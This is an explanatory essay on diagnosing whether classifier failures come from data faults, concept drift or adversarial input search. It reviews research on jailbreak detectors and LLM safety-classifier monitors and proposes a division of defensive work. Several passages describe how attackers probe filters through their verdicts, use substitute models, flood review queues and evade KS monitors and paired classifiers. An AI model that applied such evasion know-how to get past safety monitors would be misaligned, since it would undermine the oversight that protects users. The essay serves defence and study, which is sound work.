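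Hardening a classifier against attacks can also make it rely more on features that drift later makes unreliable. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features, which determine the answer, from spurious features, which often accompany it. In a photograph of a water bird, the bird is a core feature and the lake behind it is a spurious one.

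Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number as θ·x. If an attacker can change x by a total distance of at most ε, the prediction can move by at most

ε‖θ‖₂ = ε sqrt(θ₁² + θ₂² + ...)

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature nearly always have the same value, and an attacker can move the input a distance of ε. A model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and ignores the spurious one can be off by ε. A model that gives each feature a weight of one half can be off by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the change between them. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model. If drift then reduces the spurious feature from 1 to 0 while the core feature stays at 1, the first model still predicts 1 but the second predicts one half.

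The result depends on how the developer limits the attacker. If each feature can change by up to ε separately, both models can be off by ε, so splitting the weight doesn't help. Moayeri and colleagues show that relying on the spurious feature helps again if its values are on a larger scale, because the same ε then changes it proportionally less. They also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five datasets and found that these relied more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers did.

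Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. They trained one classifier, used it to alter the training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. When the size of the alteration was limited separately for each feature, the alterations could reduce the second classifier's reliance on a spurious feature that was only moderately correlated with the label. If the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one, they reduced that reliance even when the correlation was very strong. The experiments used artificial data with two known features. The operator of a real filter rarely knows which of thousands of features are spurious, and so can't easily predict whether hardening will help with the next change.

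### Thresholds for real users

Even an unhardened detector can treat ordinary users as attackers if their inputs differ from those the developers used to set its threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) measures this for five jailbreak detectors. Four read signals inside the language model, and one reads only the text. All five were tested with four language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

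They first set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model flagged more than 5%.

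When Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak from the second collection, the rates at which prompts were flagged barely changed, so those prompts explained little of the gap between the collections. The small size of the curated sample, 200 prompts, didn't explain it either, since equally small samples of real prompts gave a lower false positive rate. An operator who saw only that a detector was flagging 20% of prompts instead of 5% might still reasonably suspect a wave of attacks.

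Setting the threshold on real prompts brings the false positive rate back to about 5%, but the detector then misses more attacks. The figures for a simple classifier trained on the language models' internal signals show how many more:

| Language model | Harmless real prompts flagged, curated threshold | Jailbreaks caught, curated threshold | Jailbreaks caught, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
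| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Much of the detection at the original threshold therefore depended on flagging too many harmless prompts. At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that read internal signals caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. Small changes in the threshold can also greatly affect how many jailbreaks a detector catches. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

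These differences are between collections of prompts, not changes over time in one service. But if a service's users began to write differently, a threshold that was once right could cause the same problem.

Hardening a detector against one suspected attack can also weaken it against others. The detector MTK compares each prompt with stored examples of harmless and harmful ones. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful examples with ones resembling a particular family of jailbreaks. With Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection fell even for the targeted family, from 43.8% to 32.4%, and for the others it fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. If the suspected attack is really drift, the operator accepts such losses without stopping an attack.

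### A thousand innocent accounts

The cost to users grows when the operator acts against accounts instead of single inputs. Suppose the file service has a million accounts, ten of which are searching for files that pass. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about 1,000 innocent accounts. Even if it also catches all ten searchers, only 1% of its flags are right. The table assumes ten minutes to review each flagged account:

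| False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Highest possible share of correct flags | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 168 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,668 hours |

These figures are for a single round of checks. If the operator repeats the check weekly and the false alarms fall on a new random set of accounts each time, about 51,000 innocent accounts will have been flagged at least once after a year. If the same unusual users trigger the alarm every week, the total stays near 1,000, but the operator may take the repeated flags as mounting evidence of guilt.

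An outside event can raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. Detectors that look for similar queries rely on ordinary inputs being well spread out, an assumption that Hooda and colleagues describe as a best case for the defence. Suppose a popular open-source program receives an urgent security fix, and thousands of developers rebuild it and upload nearly identical files on the same day. A detector that compares uploads across accounts could misclassify these as one person testing variants. If the rate rises to 1%, the detector flags 10,000 innocent accounts, and the ten searchers make up only about one in a thousand of the flagged accounts.

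Changes in shopping habits can create the same problem for a fraud detector. When shops closed in the spring of 2020, many people started buying things online that they had always bought in person. A detector trained on earlier spending could wrongly flag a customer's first large order from an unfamiliar website as stolen-card fraud.

Blocking people during drift can appear to work. After a week, most developers have uploaded their rebuilt programs and flags fall back to 1,000. An operator who closed 10,000 accounts may conclude that this stopped an attack, although the flags would have fallen anyway. The closures also remove evidence, because if the cause is a new compiler, the first accounts flagged may belong to its earliest users, whose files the operator needs for retraining.

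### When a miss would be catastrophic

The obvious reply is that some misses are so harmful that the operator should assume an attack whenever there is doubt. Let p be the probability that a flagged account belongs to an attacker, L the cost of letting an attack succeed, and C the cost of blocking an innocent user. If blocking always stops the attack, it is better than doing nothing when

pL > (1 − p)C

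With p at 1%, this holds if a successful attack does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block. With p at 0.1%, the ratio must exceed 999. Either condition could easily hold if one harmful file could shut down a hospital, and blocking a thousand innocent users could then be justified.

This argument holds only if blocking prevents the catastrophe. If the filter misses harmful files because of a new compiler, closing suspicious accounts won't help it catch similar files from everyone else. Freezing updates for fear of poisoning prolongs the problem. An attacker with spare accounts may also lose little when the operator closes one. Wrongly assuming an attack is safer than wrongly assuming drift only if the response also reduces the harm when there is no attacker, or if the operator keeps looking for drift at the same time.

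The operator can also do something between blocking and nothing, such as holding a flagged account's new uploads for a day while a person reviews them. Suppose a wrongful block costs 100 units, and a delay with review costs 2 units and stops 95% of attacks. The average costs per flagged account are then:

| Chance that the account is hostile | Cost of a successful attack | Do nothing | Block | Delay and review |
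|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 99 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 | 100 | 3 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 502 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 52 |

Delay does the least harm in three of the four cases because nearly all the affected accounts are innocent, and a delay harms them much less than a block would. In the third case, a missed attack does so much harm that blocking is better unless review stops more than 99% of attacks. Blocking is also better if the operator can't hold an upload long enough to examine it, for example because a harmful command would take effect at once.

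A delay does little harm only if it is short. If staff can review 1,000 accounts a day and an event causes 10,000 to be flagged, the last users wait ten days, which for a developer with an urgent security fix is almost as bad as being blocked. The operator can review the accounts that could do the most harm first and release low-risk uploads automatically after a fixed time. If every upload were released on a timer, an attacker could fill the queue with false alarms and wait for a harmful file to go through.

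## Finding the cause of an alarm and dividing the defence

An operator learns from an alarm that the uploads, scores or errors have changed, but rarely why. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who work on machine learning systems at banks, online shops and technology companies. Participants could easily detect that their data had changed, but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. Faults in the data were the most common kind of failure and came up in six of the seven groups. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the software that imports its data.

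The causes they describe are faults and ordinary changes, not attackers. This may be partly because the participants described themselves as data scientists, engineers or business staff, so the study may have missed what security teams see.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing a change to its source with a system map, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the ones it influences, for example from raw data to features, features to scores, and scores to decisions. If a feature has changed but nothing that feeds into it has, the fault is probably in the step that computes it. The operator first identifies which team's part of the system the change comes from, then which component, and looks for a cause outside the system only after ruling out internal ones.

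The proposal lists software faults, data-quality problems and natural change as causes, but not an attacker. On a map limited to these causes, an adversarial input search would look like an unexplained change in what users do, and might be classified as "cannot determine". However, the maps already allow arrows from the system's decisions back to the outside world, so they could represent a search with an arrow from the filter's verdicts to an account's next uploads.

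*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, mentions misuse of the model and data poisoning only in passing as possible causes. Its main example is an alert about a drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older customers, a competitor's sale or a broken data format could each explain the drop, and the right response would be to wait, retrain or repair, depending on the cause. An operator who also considers attackers has to test a fourth explanation and prepare a different response for it.

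### Ruling out a data fault

It makes sense to start with easy checks and leave hand labelling and experiments on live traffic until later. The order below is an inference from the definitions of drift and search and has not been tested, so an operator should try it on past incidents before relying on it.

The cheapest check, for a data fault, is to compare the features that the old and new parsers produce from the same stored files.

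Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show what can go wrong without this check. They used data from a music-streaming service whose classifier predicts which customers will leave. In one scenario, customers used the service less. In another, a failed database operation recorded zero activity for a random half of customers. Recorded activity fell in both scenarios, but more customers were about to leave only in the first.

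They then estimated the classifier's F1 score without new labels by reweighting old examples to resemble the new data. This method assumes that the customers themselves have changed. Its average error was 0.01 when they had changed and 0.16 when the database operation had failed. In the second case, assuming that the score hadn't changed gave an error of 0.09, so reweighting based on the wrong diagnosis was less accurate than leaving the score unadjusted.

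Identical features don't rule out every fault, because something may have damaged the files before the service stored them. A fault that affects all users at once is more likely to be internal. One focus group described errors that changed in every group of customers, though in different ways, because a system that supplied their data had an outage. A parser failure confined to a few accounts may come from files that someone deliberately malformed.

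### Who sent the files, and what they sent before

Next, the operator can check whether the missed files come from many accounts or a few. If p_i is the share of these files that account i sent, the effective number of accounts is

N = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + ...)

If 200 accounts sent one file each, N is 200. If one account sent half of the files and 100 others split the rest equally, N is about 4. The operator should compare N with its usual value, because a large software company can dominate the uploads on any day.

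A low N points to a single source but not necessarily to an attack, since the first company to adopt a new compiler could produce a low N too. A high N doesn't rule out an attack, because the campaigns that Anthropic reported used thousands of accounts.

The query record can give stronger evidence. For each missed file, the operator checks the record for similar earlier uploads, including blocked ones, and for scores that cluster near the threshold. A series of blocked variants that ends as soon as one passes suggests that the sender was using the verdicts to choose files. If a sender ignored the verdicts and uploaded 500 variants in random order, and only one passed, the chance that it came last would be 1 in 500.

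This pattern is evidence that the uploads depended on the filter, but not that the sender was hostile, because a build tool that retries failed uploads leaves the same trace. An empty record is weak evidence of innocence, because an attacker may have searched on a substitute model or used queries too different from one another to match.

### Comparing filters and changing them

The operator can also compare the deployed filter with a hidden one that outsiders can't query. Sethi and Kantardzic detected simulated attacks this way. If the hidden filter blocks files that the deployed one has recently started to pass, someone may have adapted to the deployed one.

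To be useful, the hidden filter has to rely on different features or training data, but then a new compiler may also affect the two filters differently, so they can disagree without an attack. When both filters miss a file, the cause may be drift, or an attacker may have made the file look harmless in every respect.

A more direct test is to change the filter for part of the traffic and see whether the inputs change in response, which is the idea behind Gower-Winter and colleagues' experiment with altered verdicts. The file service could give a random half of its accounts a different filter of about the same strength, then watch which accounts start to send new variants. It should assign whole accounts, because an account that got verdicts from both filters wouldn't be responding to either one alone.

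If ten unrelated accounts do so, the probability that all of them are in the half with the new filter by chance is about one in a thousand. A single account would be in that half by chance half the time, so the test is weak evidence about a lone attacker. An attacker with accounts in both halves could also compare the two filters.

Some teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups already hold back a little traffic, computing predictions for it without acting on them. Others said that regulation or business risk ruled this out. At the file service, not acting on a verdict would mean knowingly letting harmful files through, so using a different filter on the held-back traffic is better than using none.

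### Labelling a sample

Labels show which verdicts are wrong, but not why. A random sample of passed files would reveal very little, because only about one in 5,000 is harmful even when the filter misses 200 a day.

The operator should therefore label files from the groups that the earlier checks picked out, such as those from a new compiler or those on which the two filters disagree. Blocked files from these groups are worth labelling too, because if the filter also wrongly blocks more harmless files from the new compiler, drift becomes a much better explanation than a search for harmful files that pass. To estimate error rates for all uploads from such a sample, the operator must record how likely each file was to be selected and weight the results accordingly.

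### The two stories compared

Suppose late labels have identified the 200 harmful files that the filter missed on one day. In one scenario, a new compiler caused the extra 100 misses. In the other, one person tried 500 variants and then uploaded 100 copies of the one that passed. The table assumes that each of the other missed files came from a different account.

| Check | New compiler | One person's search | Basis for the check |
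|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new parser | Same features | Same features | Definition of a data fault |
| Effective number of accounts | 200 | About 4 | Inference from the definitions |
| Similar earlier uploads | Ordinary versions of many programs | 499 blocked variants, then one that passes | Tests on images and prompts |
| Hidden filter | May miss the same files | Blocks the variant if it uses features the attacker left alone | Simulated attacks |
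| Different filter for half the accounts | The same kinds of file keep arriving | New variants, if the account is in that half and the new filter blocks the old one | Simulations of a related method |
| Labelled sample | Mistakes across many files from the compiler | One file and its copies | Definition of an error |

If the new compiler caused the alarm, the operator can retrain the filter on labelled files from that compiler. If an adversarial search caused it, the operator should hold the account's new uploads for review, add the variant to a permanent test set and expect another search after the repair.

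The results would be less clear if the attacker had searched on a substitute model and sent each copy from a different account. The effective number of accounts would be 200 again, and the query record would contain no blocked variants. The copies would still be identical, which a new compiler doesn't explain. If the attacker also varied the copies, the hidden filter might provide the only clue. If that filter missed them too, the operator would have to accept "cannot determine" for now.

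Even then, the operator can retrain on files with independently verified labels, which helps against both drift and adversarial search, and then check whether the misses return. If they return within days of every update, someone is probably adapting to the filter.

### Monitors for safety classifiers

Operators of language models face the same problem with safety classifiers, which block harmful prompts and answers. In the unreviewed preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on four such classifiers. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference.

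It raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but Leong counted only 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections. In the others, an alarm went off before the change or in a matching stream that contained no change. With 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. That average ranged from about 24 to 94 depending on the classifier and the kind of change.

These results are weak evidence about whether the monitor can detect a failing classifier. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, so the proportion of harmful prompts changed along with the wording. A classifier that labelled every prompt correctly would give the harmful ones higher scores and set off the alarm. One of the five changes was meant to hide harmful requests in long texts, but the software cut the texts short, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless text.

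The change was also complete, with every prompt after the 500th coming from the new source. In a simulation with mixed traffic, the monitor with 100 scores reached 80% detection only when the new source supplied at least 20% of the prompts. This matches the rough calculation that a KS test on 100 inputs needs about 20 hostile ones. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share after about 930 prompts. But its false alarm rate on varied harmless traffic was 6.6% in one test run and 100% in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

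In a test with one classifier, the KS monitor's false alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing. Setting the threshold on the same mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. An operator who sees a jump in alarms should therefore check whether the mix of harmless uses has changed before suspecting an attack.

In Leong's evasion tests, inputs altered to fool one classifier usually escaped its KS monitor. A second classifier flagged most of them and reacted much less to random alterations, but an attacker with full access to both classifiers could often get past both. Leong did not compare the second classifier's reaction to these attacks with its reaction to ordinary drift, so it is unclear whether disagreement between classifiers can distinguish an attack from a new kind of harmless prompt.

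The preprint also describes a data fault specific to monitors built on reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Leong limited three such models to 16 tokens (short pieces of text) per response. The hidden text used up the limit, and none of the models returned a valid score in 100 attempts. The software then recorded a default score, which an operator could mistake for a real one.

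Automatic responses can also fail unnoticed. After an alarm, Leong's system reweighted old examples to resemble the new prompts. For three of the four classifiers, it gave every example the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had practically no effect.

### Monitoring the risk of missed harm

Two other papers try to monitor harmful mistakes more directly. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines five monitors for a classifier of toxic comments. They track changes in the text as a whole, in attacks on people's identity, in the classifier's uncertainty, in predicted toxicity and in the share of comments that are toxic but missed.

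On later comments from one dataset, the measure of overall change was 0.08, far below its limit of 0.30. Yet the share of toxic comments that were missed had risen by 1.2 percentage points, more than twice its limit. This suggests that a test on all inputs can overlook changes in a rare class. But the monitor for missed comments used the true labels, which a live operator wouldn't have in time. The result also depends on where Xin and colleagues set the limits. On a second dataset the overall measure reached 0.28, so a slightly lower limit would have produced an alarm.

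After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 examples, mostly chosen because the classifier is likely to get them wrong. On the second dataset, this raised the share of toxic comments caught from 71% to 85%, compared with 82% for a random balanced sample. That dataset includes comments collected to be difficult for classifiers, but nobody adapted them to DriftGuard. Xin and colleagues leave adversarial behaviour to future work.

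Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate a safety classifier's mistakes without current labels. They train two small models to predict from the classifier's internal signals whether its verdict is wrong, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones. The system reverses a verdict that is more likely wrong than right, and raises an alarm when probable mistakes become more common.

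To test the alarm, they left ten categories of harm out of the small models' training data, then gradually raised each category's share of the traffic from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 items from the new category had arrived. A KS monitor on the classifier's scores also detected the change in every run, at a median share of 13.4%. The new monitor was earlier but raised 14 false alarms in 90 tests on unchanged traffic, whereas the KS monitor raised none.

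Sandoval and Topcu call these injections attacks, but they state that their method assumes no adversary. The new material arrived on a fixed schedule and never reacted to the system. So these tests did not expose either this system or DriftGuard to an adaptive attacker. To an outsider, a classifier with corrected verdicts is still a single classifier, so an attacker could search against those verdicts in the same way.

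Another test shows the danger of a moving reference. After each repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the new category to the traffic that the monitor treats as normal. In two of five injection sequences, the last category set off no alarm because the earlier categories had already changed the reference. Without an alarm, the system requested no labels, so nobody could tell from its output whether the last category had done harm.

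### Dividing the work

These differences suggest separate responsibilities for data faults, drift and search:

| | Data fault | Concept drift | Adversarial input search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit watched | Each processing step | All uploads, and groups such as files from one compiler | Accounts, and similar uploads across accounts |
| Statistic | Missing values, failed jobs, differences between parser versions | Score distribution, count near the threshold, error rate on labelled samples | Similarity to earlier queries, order of verdicts, disagreement with a hidden filter |
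| Time scale | Minutes to a day | Days to months | Minutes to weeks, with records kept for longer |
| Evaluation | Replay of stored files | Tests on later files | Simulated attackers who know the defence and have a fixed query budget |
| First response | Repair or roll back | Recalibrate, or retrain on verified labels | Hold suspected accounts' uploads for a short review and keep their files out of training until verified |
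| Owner | Data engineers | Model team | Security team |

The focus groups suggest that problems will arise where teams' responsibilities meet. Data engineers usually checked the stored data and model teams checked the predictions, and participants often traced a strange prediction to a fault in a system that another team ran. Participants also kept records of software versions and settings, but one team did not automatically compare these with the alarms.

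At the file service, a shared log could list parser releases, filter updates, account closures and alarms in chronological order. The model team could then see whether misses return after each update, and the security team could see whether a wave of suspicious accounts began with a new compiler. The teams also need to agree on who can stop a response. For example, the security team might be allowed to keep certain files out of the next retraining, and the model team to ask for a delay before the security team closes accounts in bulk.

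One team in the focus groups reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as the number of missing values and the distribution of predictions. This suits data faults and broad drift, but a small adversarial search may change only one signal, so the security team shouldn't have to wait for other signals to change.

### Errors and attacks in law and standards

The EU AI Act makes a similar division. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A separate paragraph requires resilience to outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including through data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028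 for those in regulated products. A classifier that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but a filter for uploaded files probably would not.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning describes evasion as an attack in which someone alters an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong, and it treats poisoning separately. Because the taxonomy classifies attacks, by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge, it doesn't cover ordinary drift. An operator planning monitoring would need both this taxonomy, which leaves out the new compiler, and the published system maps, which leave out the attacker.
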